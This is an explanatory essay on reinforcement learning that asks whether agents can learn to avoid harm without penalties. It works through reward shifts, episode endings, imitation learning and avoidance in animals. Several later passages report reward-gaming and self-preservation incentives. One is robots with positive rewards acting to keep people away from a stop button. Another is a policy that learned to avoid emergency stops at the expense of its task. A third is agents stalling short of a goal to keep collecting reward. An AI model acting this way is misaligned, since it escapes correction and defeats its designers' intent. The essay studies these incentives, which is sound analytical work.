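# Can a system that never experiences negative outcomes learn to avoid harm?

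## What counts as a negative outcome, a negative signal and an anti-value?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and adjusts its behaviour to collect a larger total over time. In a board game, for example, a win can count as +1 and a loss as −1. Designers often combine rewards with penalties, much as people train animals with treats and scoldings. This raises the question of whether a program that had never received a penalty, or had never encountered a bad outcome of any kind, would learn to avoid harm.

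A self-driving car should not have to hit pedestrians to learn to avoid them, and its designers cannot list every hazard in advance. *Learning to Be Cautious* (Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car that meets a snow-covered road for the first time. The road is more dangerous than before and looks unlike anything the car has learned from. If safe behaviour depends on bad experience, someone has to supply that experience or a substitute for it. People who disagree about whether safe behaviour depends on bad experience often mean different things by "negative", and the differences are easiest to see once the basic terms are defined.

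### The vocabulary, with a robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a post room to an office on the same floor. It can take a long corridor, which needs ten moves, or a short cut past an open stairwell, which needs four. On the short cut the robot may fall down the stairs, or it may knock into a passer-by who is coming up them. (The robot and its numbers are invented for illustration.)

In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their reinforcement learning textbook, Sutton and Barto (2018) call the decision-maker the *agent* and everything outside it the *environment*. Even a robot's motors and sensors usually count as part of the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its situation, the *state*, and picks an *action*. The environment then produces a new state and a *reward*, a single number that may be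 positive, zero or negative. The agent's *policy*, its rule for acting, gives the probability of each available action in each state.

The agent's aim is a large total of reward over the long run, so an action with a poor immediate reward can still be the right one. The total from time $t$ onwards is the *return*:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward counts, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1, distant rewards count almost as much as near ones. The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. The value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy.

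Many tasks divide into separate runs, such as one game of chess or one trip through a maze. Each run is an *episode*, and it ends at *termination*, when the agent enters a terminal state. A terminal state has a value of zero by definition. Sutton and Barto treat it as a state that leads only back to itself and always gives zero reward.

Suppose each of the robot's deliveries is one episode. The robot receives a reward of 10 when it hands over the parcel and 0 on every other step, and $\gamma$ is 0.95. If nothing goes wrong, the value of the corridor is $10 \times 0.95^9$, or about 6.3, and that of the short cut is $10 \times 0.95^3$, or about 8.6. The short cut has a higher value only because the same reward arrives sooner and is discounted less.

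### Four things that "negative" can mean

One meaning of "negative" is a reward below zero. Sutton and Barto describe a hole of golf as a task in which every stroke, even a perfect putt, gets a reward of −1 until the ball drops. When the ball is on the green, one putt from the hole, its position has a value of −1, so the putt that sinks it brings exactly the reward the agent predicted. This isn't a bad outcome, because holing the ball is what the agent is learning to do. The negative rewards give long rounds a lower total than short ones, just as designers often give a maze-running robot −1 per step so that it finishes sooner.

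Results can also be worse than expected, or worse than average, while every reward stays at zero or above. If a cleaning trolley delays the robot by five steps on the short cut, the delivery still earns a reward of 10, but the return is about 6.6 instead of the usual 8.6. If the robot tries both routes equally often and has no accidents, its average return is about 7.4, and the corridor's return is about 1.1 below that. Many learning algorithms compare each attempt with an average of this kind and make below-average attempts less likely. Such an algorithm would push the robot away from the corridor, which is the safe route, even though no reward was negative.

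From here on, a *negative signal* means any training information that makes a behaviour less likely. It can be a penalty, a below-average score or an example that a trainer has marked as wrong. The definition is deliberately wide, so it covers both the corridor's poor result and a fine for speeding.

Bad events in the world are a separate matter again. A *negative outcome* is an event that is bad for the agent or for someone else, whether or not any number records it. Sutton and Barto's pole-balancing task shows how loosely the event and the number are tied. A cart on a track must keep a hinged pole upright, and the attempt fails if the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track. A designer can pay +1 for every step without a failure and end the episode when one comes. Alternatively, the designer can let the task continue, pay nothing while the pole stands, and charge −1 for each failure.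 The pole falls in the same way under both schemes, and under both the agent does best by keeping it up as long as possible. Yet only one of the schemes contains a negative reward. (How far a designer can shift rewards up or down without changing what the agent learns depends, among other things, on whether the task comes to an end.)

A harmful event may also not affect the reward. Sutton and Barto remark that one might give a can-collecting robot negative rewards when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. The robot gets those rewards only if somebody includes them and gives it a way to detect the bump or the yell. A robot that relies on a microphone would register nothing if it hit a person too startled to shout, though the collision would be just as bad for that person.

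The remaining meaning is a standing disposition to avoid something. An engineer could fit the delivery robot with a downward-facing sensor that reverses the wheels at the edge of any drop. On its first day, the robot would back away from the stairs because it was built to, though it had never fallen, received a penalty or scored below average. This is ordinary engineering. Sutton and Barto advise against using rewards to convey prior knowledge of how to do a task, and suggest building that knowledge into the agent's initial policy or value estimates instead.

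### The word "anti-value"

Discussions of safety sometimes call the object of such a disposition an "anti-value", but the word has no settled technical meaning in machine learning. It has several meanings elsewhere, but those in Marxist economics and in Spanish are unrelated to how an agent learns. *Explorations of anti-value in Francisco de Oliveira and David Harvey* (Pereira, Nakama and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Oliveira developed an idea of anti-value in the late 1980s to analyse the role of public funds in capitalism, and that Harvey later used the term for a theory of devaluation. In Spanish, *antivalores* are moral failings, and Amann Escobar (2004) uses the word in *Los antivalores en los medios y en la escuela, México* to complain about lying and intolerance in schools and on television.

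Psychology comes closer with the "anti-goal", which Carver and Scheier (1998), in *Discrepancy-Enlarging Loops, and Three Further Issues*, describe as a reference point from which a person tries to increase the distance. They liken its effect to antigravity. Their terms can mislead readers who know reinforcement learning, because they come from feedback control, where a *negative* loop shrinks the gap between a person and a standard, and so serves approach, while a *positive* loop widens the gap, and so serves avoidance. Carver and Scheier also expect that a goal-seeking loop will at some point limit or override the avoidance. That seems right for the robot too, because a disposition to keep away from stairs does not specify where to go, and a robot with no other disposition could satisfy it by staying in the post room.

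From here on, an *anti-value* is something that an agent is disposed to avoid for its own sake, not merely something it finds less rewarding. The two can produce identical behaviour for a long time. Suppose building work slows the short cut to twelve moves, which lowers its value to about 5.7. A robot that follows only the rewards will now use the corridor on every trip, and someone who watched it for a month might conclude that it avoids the stairwell. But it will return to the short cut as soon as the work ends. A robot for which the stairwell was an anti-value would have kept to the corridor before, during and after the work.

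An agent with an anti-value in this sense may still accept what it opposes when the alternative is bad enough, just as a person who hates needles may still get vaccinated. Engineers use the term "constraint" for something stricter, a fixed limit on harm that no amount of reward can override.

### Harm to the agent and harm to others

The robot's two possible accidents look alike to a human observer because a careful robot would avoid both, but they are very different for a reward-maximising agent.

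When the robot falls, the episode ends before the parcel arrives. The robot misses the reward of 10, the terminal state has a value of zero, and the return is 0 instead of about 8.6. Even without a penalty, the fall appears in the agent's experience as a lower return, provided that the rewards the agent would otherwise have collected are positive.

Knocking into the passer-by may not reduce the robot's return. If the collision does not slow it down, the robot still reaches the office on the fourth move, receives its reward of 10 and earns the same return of 8.6 as on an empty landing. A learning algorithm that compares the returns from the two trips will find no difference, even after a thousand collisions. The state may also lack information. If the robot's sensors do not detect people, no policy can make it act differently depending on whether somebody is on the stairs.

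Harm to the agent does not always reduce its reward, though. In Sutton and Barto's can-collecting example, a robot that runs its battery flat has to wait for a rescue, then carries on with a full charge. The designers have to specify a reward of −3 for the breakdown because it does not end the robot's run. Harm to others, meanwhile, sometimes does reduce the agent's reward. The passer-by might complain, and the building's manager might switch the robot off for the afternoon. If the robot's task ran across many deliveries, it would then lose reward from that collision, as it would from a fall. But the loss would result from the complaint, so a robot that learned from it could as easily learn to avoid being seen as to avoid hitting people.

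### The two claims

The necessity claim is that an agent will not act safely unless negative signals have played a part in its training. Opponents reply that an agent can act safely after *positive-only training* if it has some other source of caution. In positive-only training, the agent either receives no negative rewards or sees only examples of good behaviour.

The plausibility of either claim depends largely on what "negative" means. If a negative signal is anything that makes a behaviour less likely, the necessity claim is nearly true by arithmetic. A policy's action probabilities add up to one in every state, so training that makes one action more likely must make some other action less likely. The claim looks doubtful if a negative signal has to be a reward below zero, since the pole-balancer can do its job with rewards of +1 alone. The remaining dispute falls between these two meanings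 and concerns what an agent can learn when nothing in its training marks harm as worse than the alternatives. It is sharpest for harm that has no bad consequences for the agent.

An experiment by Mohammedalamen and colleagues shows how much the answer depends on what counts as a negative outcome. Their agent looked at images of handwritten digits and chose among eleven actions. Ten were guesses at the digit, which earned a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The eleventh, which the researchers describe as asking for help, always earned 0.25. After training, they showed the agent pictures of clothing, for which it had never received any reward. A conventional agent, which took the action with the highest predicted reward, asked for help less than 2 per cent of the time. Another version planned for the least favourable of twenty guesses about what the rewards might be. It asked for help 89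 per cent of the time when it faced one clothing image at a time, but only 29 per cent of the time when it had to find a single policy for the whole collection of images.

Both versions had learned from the same rewards, none of them below zero, so penalties cannot explain the difference in caution. This is good evidence that an agent can become cautious without penalties, at least in this task (the researchers' next task does penalize wrong answers). It is much weaker evidence that an agent can do without negative signals in the wide sense, because a wrong guess brought a reward of 0 where asking for help would have brought 0.25, and the agent met that shortfall throughout its training. A wrong answer also harmed only the agent itself, by losing it some reward.

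## Can an agent whose rewards are never negative learn to avoid anything?

An agent whose rewards are never negative can learn to avoid an event if the event leaves it with less reward than it would otherwise have collected. The agent compares totals, and 5 is less than 10 just as −5 is less than 0. Shifting every reward by the same amount can still change what the agent does if its actions affect how soon its run ends.

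### Adding a constant to every reward

Take a task that never ends, and let the designer add the same number $b$ to every reward. Since $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots$ equals $1/(1-\gamma)$ for any discount factor below 1, the return becomes

$$G'_t = (R_{t+1} + b) + \gamma (R_{t+2} + b) + \gamma^2 (R_{t+3} + b) + \dots = G_t + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}$$

In an endless task, adding a constant $b$ to every reward raises the value of every state by $b/(1-\gamma)$ under every policy, so the order of the values and the best policy stay the same. In the endless version of the pole-balancing task, for instance, adding 1 to every reward changes the reward for a failure from −1 to 0 and the reward for every other step from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, each value rises by 10, and the best way to move the cart doesn't change. An endless task with penalties can therefore be restated using only positive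 rewards.

### What an ending does to the sum

If the run stops after $n$ more rewards, the constant contributes only $b(1-\gamma^n)/(1-\gamma)$. This amount depends on $n$, which the agent's actions may affect. A positive constant therefore rewards the agent for lasting longer, and a negative one penalizes it for doing so.

Suppose each time step for the delivery robot is now a whole shift, and the discount factor is 0.9. A shift on the corridor gives a reward of 1. A shift on the short cut gives 3, because the robot delivers more parcels, but half of these shifts end with a fall that wrecks the robot and ends its run. Always taking the corridor has a value of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. The value $V$ of always taking the short cut satisfies $V = 3 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times V$, which gives 5.45. The corridor is therefore the better choice, even though every shift gives a reward of at least 1 and falling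 carries no penalty.

Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action from experience, can discover this by trial and error. *ReBound* (2026), a paper on agile driving, gives the usual calculation for a car whose episode ends when it crashes. After an ordinary step, the program moves its estimate towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. After a crash, it moves the estimate towards the reward alone. Suppose the robot has already learned that the corridor is worth 10. A safe shift on the short cut then produces a target of $3 + 0.9 \times 10 = 12$. A fall produces a target of 3, which is lower only because the 9 that would have followed is missing. The average of the two targets is 7.5, which is below 10, so the robot goes back to the corridor.

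Suppose the designer now subtracts 4 from every reward while the robot is running. The corridor then gives a reward of −3 per shift and has a value of −30. The short cut by the stairs gives −1 per shift and has a value of −1.82, because a fall ends the losses. The robot's best policy is now to take the stairs until it falls.

| Rewards per shift (corridor, short cut) | After a fall | Value of corridor | Value of short cut | Better route |
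|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 10 | 5.45 | corridor |
| 0.4 and 2.4 | 0 | 4 | 4.36 | short cut |
| −3 and −1 | 0 | −30 | −1.82 | short cut |
| −3 and −1 | −4 per shift | −30 | −34.55 | corridor |

In the last row, the wrecked robot keeps losing 4 per shift, which restores the original choice. Being wrecked is then worth −40, every value is 40 lower than it was at the start, and the corridor again leads by 4.55. To avoid penalizing a wrecked robot forever, a designer can instead subtract 40 once, on the shift in which the robot falls, in place of the usual 4.

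This is an instance of a general rule about reward shaping, which means adding extra rewards to guide learning. As *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, a 1999 theorem by Ng and colleagues shows that a designer can give each state a number, called its potential, and add rewards that track changes in potential without altering which policies are best. In tasks that end, the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions, and a standard way to ensure this is to give every terminal state a potential of zero. Subtracting 4 per shift amounts to giving the working robot a potential of 40. When the robot falls, its potential drops to zero, which subtracts the full 40 from its reward.

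The second row shows that positive rewards are not always enough to make an agent protect itself. Both rewards are above zero, yet the better policy takes an even chance of destruction every shift. The short cut becomes the better route once the designer has subtracted about 0.56 from both rewards. Adding a large positive constant has the opposite effect. Suppose the short cut destroyed the robot only one time in a hundred. At rewards of 1 and 3, it would be the better route, worth 27.5 against the corridor's 10. Add 100 to both rewards and the corridor becomes the better route again, by 1,010 to about 945, so the robot gives up a reward that was originally three times as large to avoid a 1 per cent risk. How much danger the agent accepts depends on how much more it would receive by continuing to operate than the zero it receives after being destroyed.

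Designers can set that comparison without meaning to. Some systems learn a reward from people's choices between pairs of short stretches of behaviour. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines a case in which adding a constant to the learned scores does not change how well they fit the choices, so the data cannot determine the constant. If episodes vary in length, the constant can determine whether the agent does best by ending them. One solution is to learn the scores from data that includes the zero-reward steps after an episode ends.

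### A theorem about certain death

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove two results for extreme cases. They study idealised agents of the AIXI family, mathematical models of general intelligence that no real computer could run. In both proofs, the agent knows the true probabilities of its environment and always takes the action with the highest value. It dies when the environment stops sending it observations and rewards. Martin and colleagues show that, for such an agent, dying has the same value as entering a permanent state with a reward of zero.

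In Theorem 7, Martin and colleagues show that an agent whose rewards are bounded and never negative won't take an action that leads to certain, immediate death. Nothing follows the fatal action, so its value is zero. They assume that at least one available action has a value other than zero, and with no negative rewards this value must be positive. The fatal action therefore can't be the best. In Theorem 8, all rewards are negative, so every action that might let the agent continue has a value below zero. The fatal action's value of zero is then the highest, and the agent takes it.

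Death is the worst outcome for this agent if its rewards are between 0 and 1, and the best if they are between −1 and 0. Theorem 7 covers only an action that is certain to kill at once. The robot with rewards of 0.4 and 2.4 meets the theorem's condition on rewards but still runs a 50 per cent risk every shift. The agent in the theorem also knows in advance which action is fatal. An agent that had to find out could not learn from its own death, because it could never observe it.

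### Learning to stay upright from a constant reward

Researchers in imitation learning came across the same effect by accident. In one popular approach, a program called the discriminator learns to tell an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs a number $D$ between 0 and 1 that is high when an action looks like the expert's, and the agent's reward increases with $D$. One common formula for the reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is always positive, while another, $\log D$, is always negative. This difference in sign can lead the agent to learn different behavior.

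In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested the positive formula on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it gets into a bad pose. They fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward, and the agent saw no expert demonstrations. It still reached about a third of the expert's score and outperformed an agent that had learned by copying the expert's actions. It could learn only from the fact that some movements led to less reward afterwards because the episode stopped. This is direct evidence that forgone reward can teach avoidance by itself, at least when the danger ends the run and the agent can fall over as often as it needs to.

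Engineers now use the effect on purpose. *HuMBLE* (2026), a paper on using recordings of human motion to train robots to move, adds a constant positive "survival reward" at every time step to discourage episodes from ending early and to keep the total reward above zero.

But an agent that is rewarded for continuing may have no reason to finish. Kostrikov and colleagues also tested a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a block, or push one block up against another, as quickly as possible. When they used the always-positive formula and the end of the episode was worth zero, the arm completely failed to reproduce the behaviour shown in 600 human demonstrations.

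Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, calculate when an agent earns more reward by delaying than by finishing its task. They assume a perfect discriminator that gives a reward of $R$ for each expert action and zero for any other. An agent that has followed the expert up to the last step can finish and earn one more $R$. Or it can stay just short of the goal, alternating a useless action with an expert one, and collect $R$ on every second step forever. From that point on, staying is worth $R\gamma/(1-\gamma^2)$, which exceeds $R$ whenever the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.618. At 0.9, staying is worth 4.7 times as much as finishing.

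Negative rewards encourage an agent to end the episode quickly, which helps only if the quickest ending is a good one. Jena and colleagues tested this in small grid worlds. In the simplest ones, where the episode could end only at the goal, agents with negative rewards learned to complete the task even when the discriminator was untrained. In others, the episode could also end in failure. For example, the agent might have to open the red door out of four, but opening any door ended the episode. Or it might have to cross a room where touching lava ended the episode, as reaching the goal did. The negative formula led to poor policies in these worlds. Each average comes from only three training runs, but the direction of the results is what we would expect when every extra step lowers the agent's total reward.

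Kostrikov and colleagues fixed this by also learning a reward for the ended state, much like the robot's −4 per shift after a fall. With this change, the arm quickly learned to imitate the demonstrations. Jena and colleagues object that a single learned reward for "ended" may not distinguish the lava from the goal, and the fixed method did badly in their worlds with several endings. They instead use the reward formula $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, so that a useless action is penalized. Penalties help here because they can mark an action as bad without relying on how it affects the length of the run.

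### Positive rewards and the pull of the familiar

The zero point has a second effect, which occurs even if the task never ends. A learning agent acts on estimates of value, which usually start near zero. Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* that, for methods of this type, adding a constant to the rewards works like changing the starting estimates.

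Suppose the building also has a goods lift, which the robot has never tried. Using the lift would safely earn a reward of 2 per shift, so that route is worth 20. The robot has begun with the corridor, and its estimate for that route is climbing from 0 towards 10. If it always picks the route with the highest estimate, it will never try the lift, whose estimate is still 0. Subtracting 4 from every reward changes this. After one shift on the corridor, the estimate for that route drops below 0, so the lift's estimate is now higher and the robot tries it. Adding 4 instead would make the robot settle on the corridor more firmly, because the true values would all be 40 higher but the estimate for an untried route would still be 0, equivalent to −40 on the original scale.

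A positive shift thus makes untried actions look worse than they are, and a negative shift makes them look better. Sun and colleagues found that in offline learning, where an agent learns only from a fixed record, a positive shift improved two existing algorithms and a negative shift made learning worse. Some of these tests used Hopper. If episodes there ended when the agent fell, the positive shift was also a survival bonus, which may explain some of the gain. They also found that a negative shift helped an agent find the goal sooner in a maze with a single reward at the far corner.

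Sun and colleagues also tested a well-known curiosity method that gives the agent a bonus for unfamiliar situations. The bonus is always positive, and adding it to Q-learning made exploration worse than using no bonus. When they subtracted a constant so that the bonus was never above zero, it helped. They concede that they have no theory for choosing the constant.

The positively shifted agent keeps to whatever it has already tried. There is some justification for calling this cautious in offline learning, where an untested action may be a blunder, but the action it has already tried can be harmful too. Suppose the robot happened to start with the short cut, and engineers repaired it after each fall and sent it out on a new run. Its estimate for the short cut would settle at 5.45, while its estimate for the corridor, which it had never tried, would still be 0. Because its rewards were positive,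 it would keep taking the short cut and falling down the stairs in half its shifts. With 4 subtracted from each reward, the robot would at least have tried the corridor, though it would not have stayed there if nothing was subtracted after a fall.

So sticking to familiar behaviour protects people only if someone has made sure that behaviour is harmless. In that case the caution comes from whoever chose the agent's early experience. It seems better to call the agent conservative than cautious. "Cautious" better describes the agent in the digit experiment that asked for help when it saw pictures of clothing, because it changed its behaviour when its situation was unfamiliar.

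### How a reward of 3 becomes a negative signal

Some algorithms subtract a *baseline*, often the average of the rewards so far, from each reward. If the robot tries both routes equally often, its average reward per shift is 2, and the rewards of 1 and 3 become −1 and +1.

A simple algorithm of this type keeps a preference score $H$ for each action and turns the scores into probabilities $\pi$. After taking action $a$ and receiving reward $R$, it updates the score for that action by

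$$H(a) \leftarrow H(a) + \alpha\,(R - \bar{R})\,(1 - \pi(a))$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the baseline and $\alpha$ is the step size. The scores of the other actions move the opposite way. If $\alpha$ is 0.1 and each route has a probability of one half, a shift on the corridor lowers the corridor's score by 0.05, and a shift on the short cut lowers that score by another 0.05.

Without the baseline, the corridor's own shift would raise the corridor's score by 0.05, but the short cut's shift would lower it by 0.15. The total is −0.1, the same as with the baseline. The baseline makes learning steadier without changing its average direction, so leaving it out doesn't remove negative signals. Q-learning has negative signals too, because a target of 3 lowers any estimate above 3.

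This version of the algorithm uses only the current shift's reward, and it pushes the robot towards the stairs. More capable methods compare the whole return with the value of the state the agent was in, and the expected difference for an action is its *advantage*. For a robot that picks its route by tossing a coin, the value of starting a shift is about 6.15. A shift on the corridor is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 6.15$, which is 0.38 above that value. A safe shift on the short cut is 2.38 above it. A fall brings a reward of 3 and nothing afterwards, which is 3.15 below it. On average the short cut has an advantage of −0.38, so the robot learns to use the corridor.

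Every reward in this example is at least 1, and the shift that ends in a fall receives a reward of 3. Yet the fall produces the largest negative number in the calculation. Giving the agent only positive rewards therefore does not keep negative signals out of its training here.

The same conversion happens in tasks that never end. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an agent that moves around a loop of three states and earns 3, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of 1 gives centred rewards of +2, −1 and −1. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values of the three states lie between about 9 and 11 before centring, and between about −1 and +1 after it. The differences between the values, which determine the agent's choices, are nearly the same, but without centring the agent also has to learn an offset of 10, or 100 if the discount factor is 0.99. When Naik and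 colleagues added a constant to all the rewards in a task, standard methods performed much worse, while centred ones were unaffected. Such a shift doesn't change the best policy in an endless task, but the agent may take much longer to find it.

### What forgone reward cannot teach

All of this avoidance depends on the agent losing reward, and the robot may not lose any by knocking down a passer-by. If the robot stays on its feet and finishes its shift using the short cut, the shift scores +2.38, and the robot becomes more likely to take that route again.

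This is easy to miss, because a robot that has learned about the falls will use the corridor, and the people on the stairs will be safe. But they are safe only because the robot can fall. If an engineer fits a rail that prevents falls, taking the stairs becomes worth $3/(1-0.9) = 30$, compared with 10 for the corridor. The robot will then use the stairs on every shift and start colliding with people.

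Forgone reward also teaches the agent to avoid events that harm nobody but cut off its reward, such as a person switching it off. For a robot with positive rewards, a stop button that ends the run cuts off reward just as the stairwell does. If an available action keeps people away from the button, the robot has a reason to take it.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) reports an experiment close to this case. A human expert could press an emergency stop while a robot policy was running, and in one test the researchers treated each stop as the end of the episode, with no reward or penalty. The policy still learned to avoid interventions, but it sacrificed everything else to do so, and its success at the task collapsed.

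Martin and colleagues point out that negative rewards would reverse the motive, so the agent would shut itself down once it was capable enough. They tentatively suggest using this as a safeguard, because the agent would shut down before it could become a threat. They admit that a suicidal agent would pose its own safety risk and that giving it a safe way to destroy itself would be hard.

*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* has a less drastic answer, which is to end the episode when the expert presses the stop but still count the value of the state that would have come next. The agent then loses no future reward by being stopped, so the stop alone gives it no reason to avoid the expert. But the agent also no longer learns from the stop that it was doing something wrong, so the researchers have to convey that with a separate reward.

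## How is avoidance learned from bad outcomes?

A penalty arrives when the harm occurs, too late for the agent to prevent it. To be useful, the penalty has to lower the value the agent assigns to earlier situations, where it still had a choice. The usual method is temporal-difference learning, in which the agent corrects each prediction by comparing it with the next one.

### How a fall lowers the value of the hallway

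Suppose the delivery robot passes through three places on its way down: the hallway, the landing and the top step. In this version a fall gives a reward of −10 and ends the trip, and nothing else gives any reward. For now the robot always walks on. Whenever it moves from a place $s$ to the next place $s'$ and receives reward $r$, it updates the value $V$ of the place it has left:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,]$$

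The amount in brackets is the *prediction error*, the gap between the robot's previous estimate and the estimate its latest experience supports. Let the step size $\alpha$ be 0.5, the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9, and every value start at 0.

| | Hallway | Landing | Top step |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first fall | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| After the second | 0 | −2.25 | −7.5 |
| After the third | −1.01 | −4.5 | −8.75 |
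| After very many | −8.1 | −9 | −10 |

The first fall produces an error of −10 at the top step, and half of that is added to the step's estimated value, which drops to −5. The values of the hallway and the landing don't change, because the next location on the route still had a value of 0 when the robot left each of them. On the second trip, the top step already has a value of −5, so the landing's error is $0.9 \times (-5) = -4.5$ and its value drops to −2.25. On the third trip, the hallway's value drops too.

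On the second trip, the landing's value dropped before the robot fell. If somebody had caught the robot on the top step, the landing's value would still have dropped to −2.25, and the hallway's value would still have dropped on the third trip. One fall can therefore lower all three values, provided the robot passes through those places again. A program that stores past trips and replays them can make the same corrections without the robot leaving the post room.

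### Why a reward spreads further back than a penalty

Q-learning values each situation by the best action available there. If the robot can turn round at any of the three places and end the trip with a reward of 0, the best action at the top step is worth 0, since going on is worth −10. Going on from the landing to the top step is therefore also worth 0, and only the action that causes the fall has a negative value. If there were a reward of 10 at the bottom instead, going on would be worth 10 from the top step, 9 from the landing and 8.1 from the hallway.

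In *Anxiety, Avoidance, and Sequential Evaluation*, Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw (2020) illustrate this asymmetry with a grid that contains one rewarding square and one punishing square. When the simulated agent assumed that it would always choose well later, every square except the punishing one had a positive value, even those right beside the danger. They think this reasoning is correct if the agent can rely on itself. For example, cars are dangerous to pedestrians, but someone who obeys the traffic signals gains little safety by staying indoors.

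The penalty does spread back if avoidance is unreliable. Suppose the robot falls one time in five when it tries to turn round on the top step. The best action there is now worth −2, so going on from the landing is worth −1.8. The penalty spreads no further back as long as the robot can still turn round safely on the landing.

An agent may also expect to fail when it wouldn't. In the model that Zorowitz and colleagues use, the agent values the next situation as a mixture of its best and worst actions:

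$$w \max_a Q(s',a) + (1-w)\min_a Q(s',a)$$

At $w = 1$ this is ordinary Q-learning. At $w = 0.5$ the top step counts as −5, even if turning round there is perfectly safe. Going on is then worth −4.5 from the landing and about −2 from the hallway, so the robot has a reason to turn back long before it reaches danger. Zorowitz and colleagues propose this as a model of anxiety. They applied it to a task in which people earn money by pumping up a balloon and lose it if the balloon bursts. Simulated agents with a lower $w$ stopped and took the money earlier, and studies have found that more anxious people also stop earlier.

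Avoidance that is excessive in a person who can cope may be sensible in a robot with poor control. Ordinary Q-learning gives a robot no reason to keep its distance from a stairwell that it predicts it can always avoid, and that prediction may be wrong.

### The avoidance paradox

*On the role of subsecond dopamine release in conditioned avoidance* describes an early experiment on learning to avoid shocks, which the Russian researcher Bekhterev designed and the American psychologist Watson adopted. A person rested a hand on two electrodes, one under the palm and one under a finger. A bell rang two seconds before a mild shock, and withdrawing the finger broke the circuit. At first people withdrew the finger when the shock came, but within a few trials they began to withdraw it before the shock.

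Early researchers thought such responses were reflexes, like the salivation of Pavlov's dogs. But the review *Avoidance learning* points out that a dog's salivation doesn't affect whether food arrives, while a successful avoidance response prevents the shock. This makes it puzzling that the response lasts. A shock taught the person to move the finger, but moving it in time prevents further shocks, so if behaviour depends on its consequences, the response should fade. Yet Gross (2006), in *Avoiding Punishment Is Its Own Reward*, notes that a monkey that has learned to press a button to avoid a bitter drink may keep pressing it even if it never tastes the drink again.

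If the absence of a shock rewards the response, we need to explain why it strengthens that action in particular, since shocks are absent nearly all the time, whatever the animal is doing. *Safety out of control* describes how early theorists struggled to explain this.

According to Mowrer's *two-factor theory*, an animal learns avoidance in two steps. It first learns to fear a warning signal because shocks have followed it. It then learns whatever action removes the signal, such as pressing a lever. In *Modeling Trait Anxiety*'s account of the theory, the animal learns this action because it reduces the fear. The reward is relief, which requires a fear that only an earlier bad experience, or a substitute for one, could have produced.

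### Relief as a prediction error

The *actor-critic* method in reinforcement learning is a close equivalent of two-factor theory. One part of the program, the critic, learns the value of each situation. The other, the actor, learns which action to choose, using the critic's prediction errors as feedback. *Absence of "Warm-Up" during Active Avoidance Learning in a Rat Model* notes that this arrangement embodies parts of two-factor theory, since changes in prediction can drive learning when there is no reward or punishment. Moutoussis, Bentall and colleagues (2008), in *A temporal difference account of avoidance learning*, also treat avoidance as temporal-difference learning.

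Suppose a rat has received shocks after a tone, so the tone now has a value of −8. The rat jumps to the other side of the box, where nothing happens and the value is 0. The prediction error is $0 + 0 - (-8) = +8$, so the actor gets a strong positive signal for jumping even though the rat received nothing. This is the reverse of the earlier case, in which a reward of 3 became a negative signal because the robot had expected more.

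The same error also updates the critic. With a step size of 0.1, the tone's value shrinks by a tenth after each successful jump, and after 20 jumps it is about −1. By then the rat has little fear of the tone, so jumping brings little relief. But nothing has lowered the preference for jumping that the actor learned from the early relief, so in this simple model the rat can go on avoiding a shock that it has almost stopped expecting. If something else lowered that preference, such as the effort of jumping, the response would eventually fade, so the model does not explain every case of lasting avoidance.

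### Does the brain treat avoidance as a reward?

In *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006) scanned the brains of 16 people as they chose between pairs of pictures. In some trials, the better picture gave a 60 per cent chance of winning a dollar and the other gave a 30 per cent chance. In others, people could lose a dollar, and the better picture gave a 60 per cent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 30 per cent for the other. Activity in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, a region near the front of the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, rose when people won a dollar or avoided losing one, and fell when they lost a dollar or missed a win.

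This supports the idea that avoidance is rewarding, but it fits the actor-critic account less neatly. Prediction errors should shrink as people learn what to expect, but the response in this region did not shrink in the second half of the experiment. Kim and colleagues also looked for a reward-type prediction error in the avoidance trials and found none. They suggest that the activity reflects the pleasure of reaching a goal. *Intersect between brain mechanisms of conditioned threat, active avoidance, and reward*, by contrast, treats the pleasantness of relief as a proxy for dopamine prediction errors. The experiment also doesn't settle the paradox, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Even the better picture led to a loss 40 per cent of the time, so people still received punishment that could sustain the behaviour.

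*Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning* (Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues, 2015) also reports behavioural evidence. Its 28 participants learned about pairs of symbols. In some pairs, one symbol won half a euro 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent of the time. In other pairs, the symbols lost half a euro with the same chances. Participants learned to avoid losses and to seek wins equally well. An ordinary Q-learning model fitted to their choices predicted that they would do worse with losses. As the model learns to avoid the bad symbol, it chooses it less often, so its estimate of how bad the symbol is stops improving.

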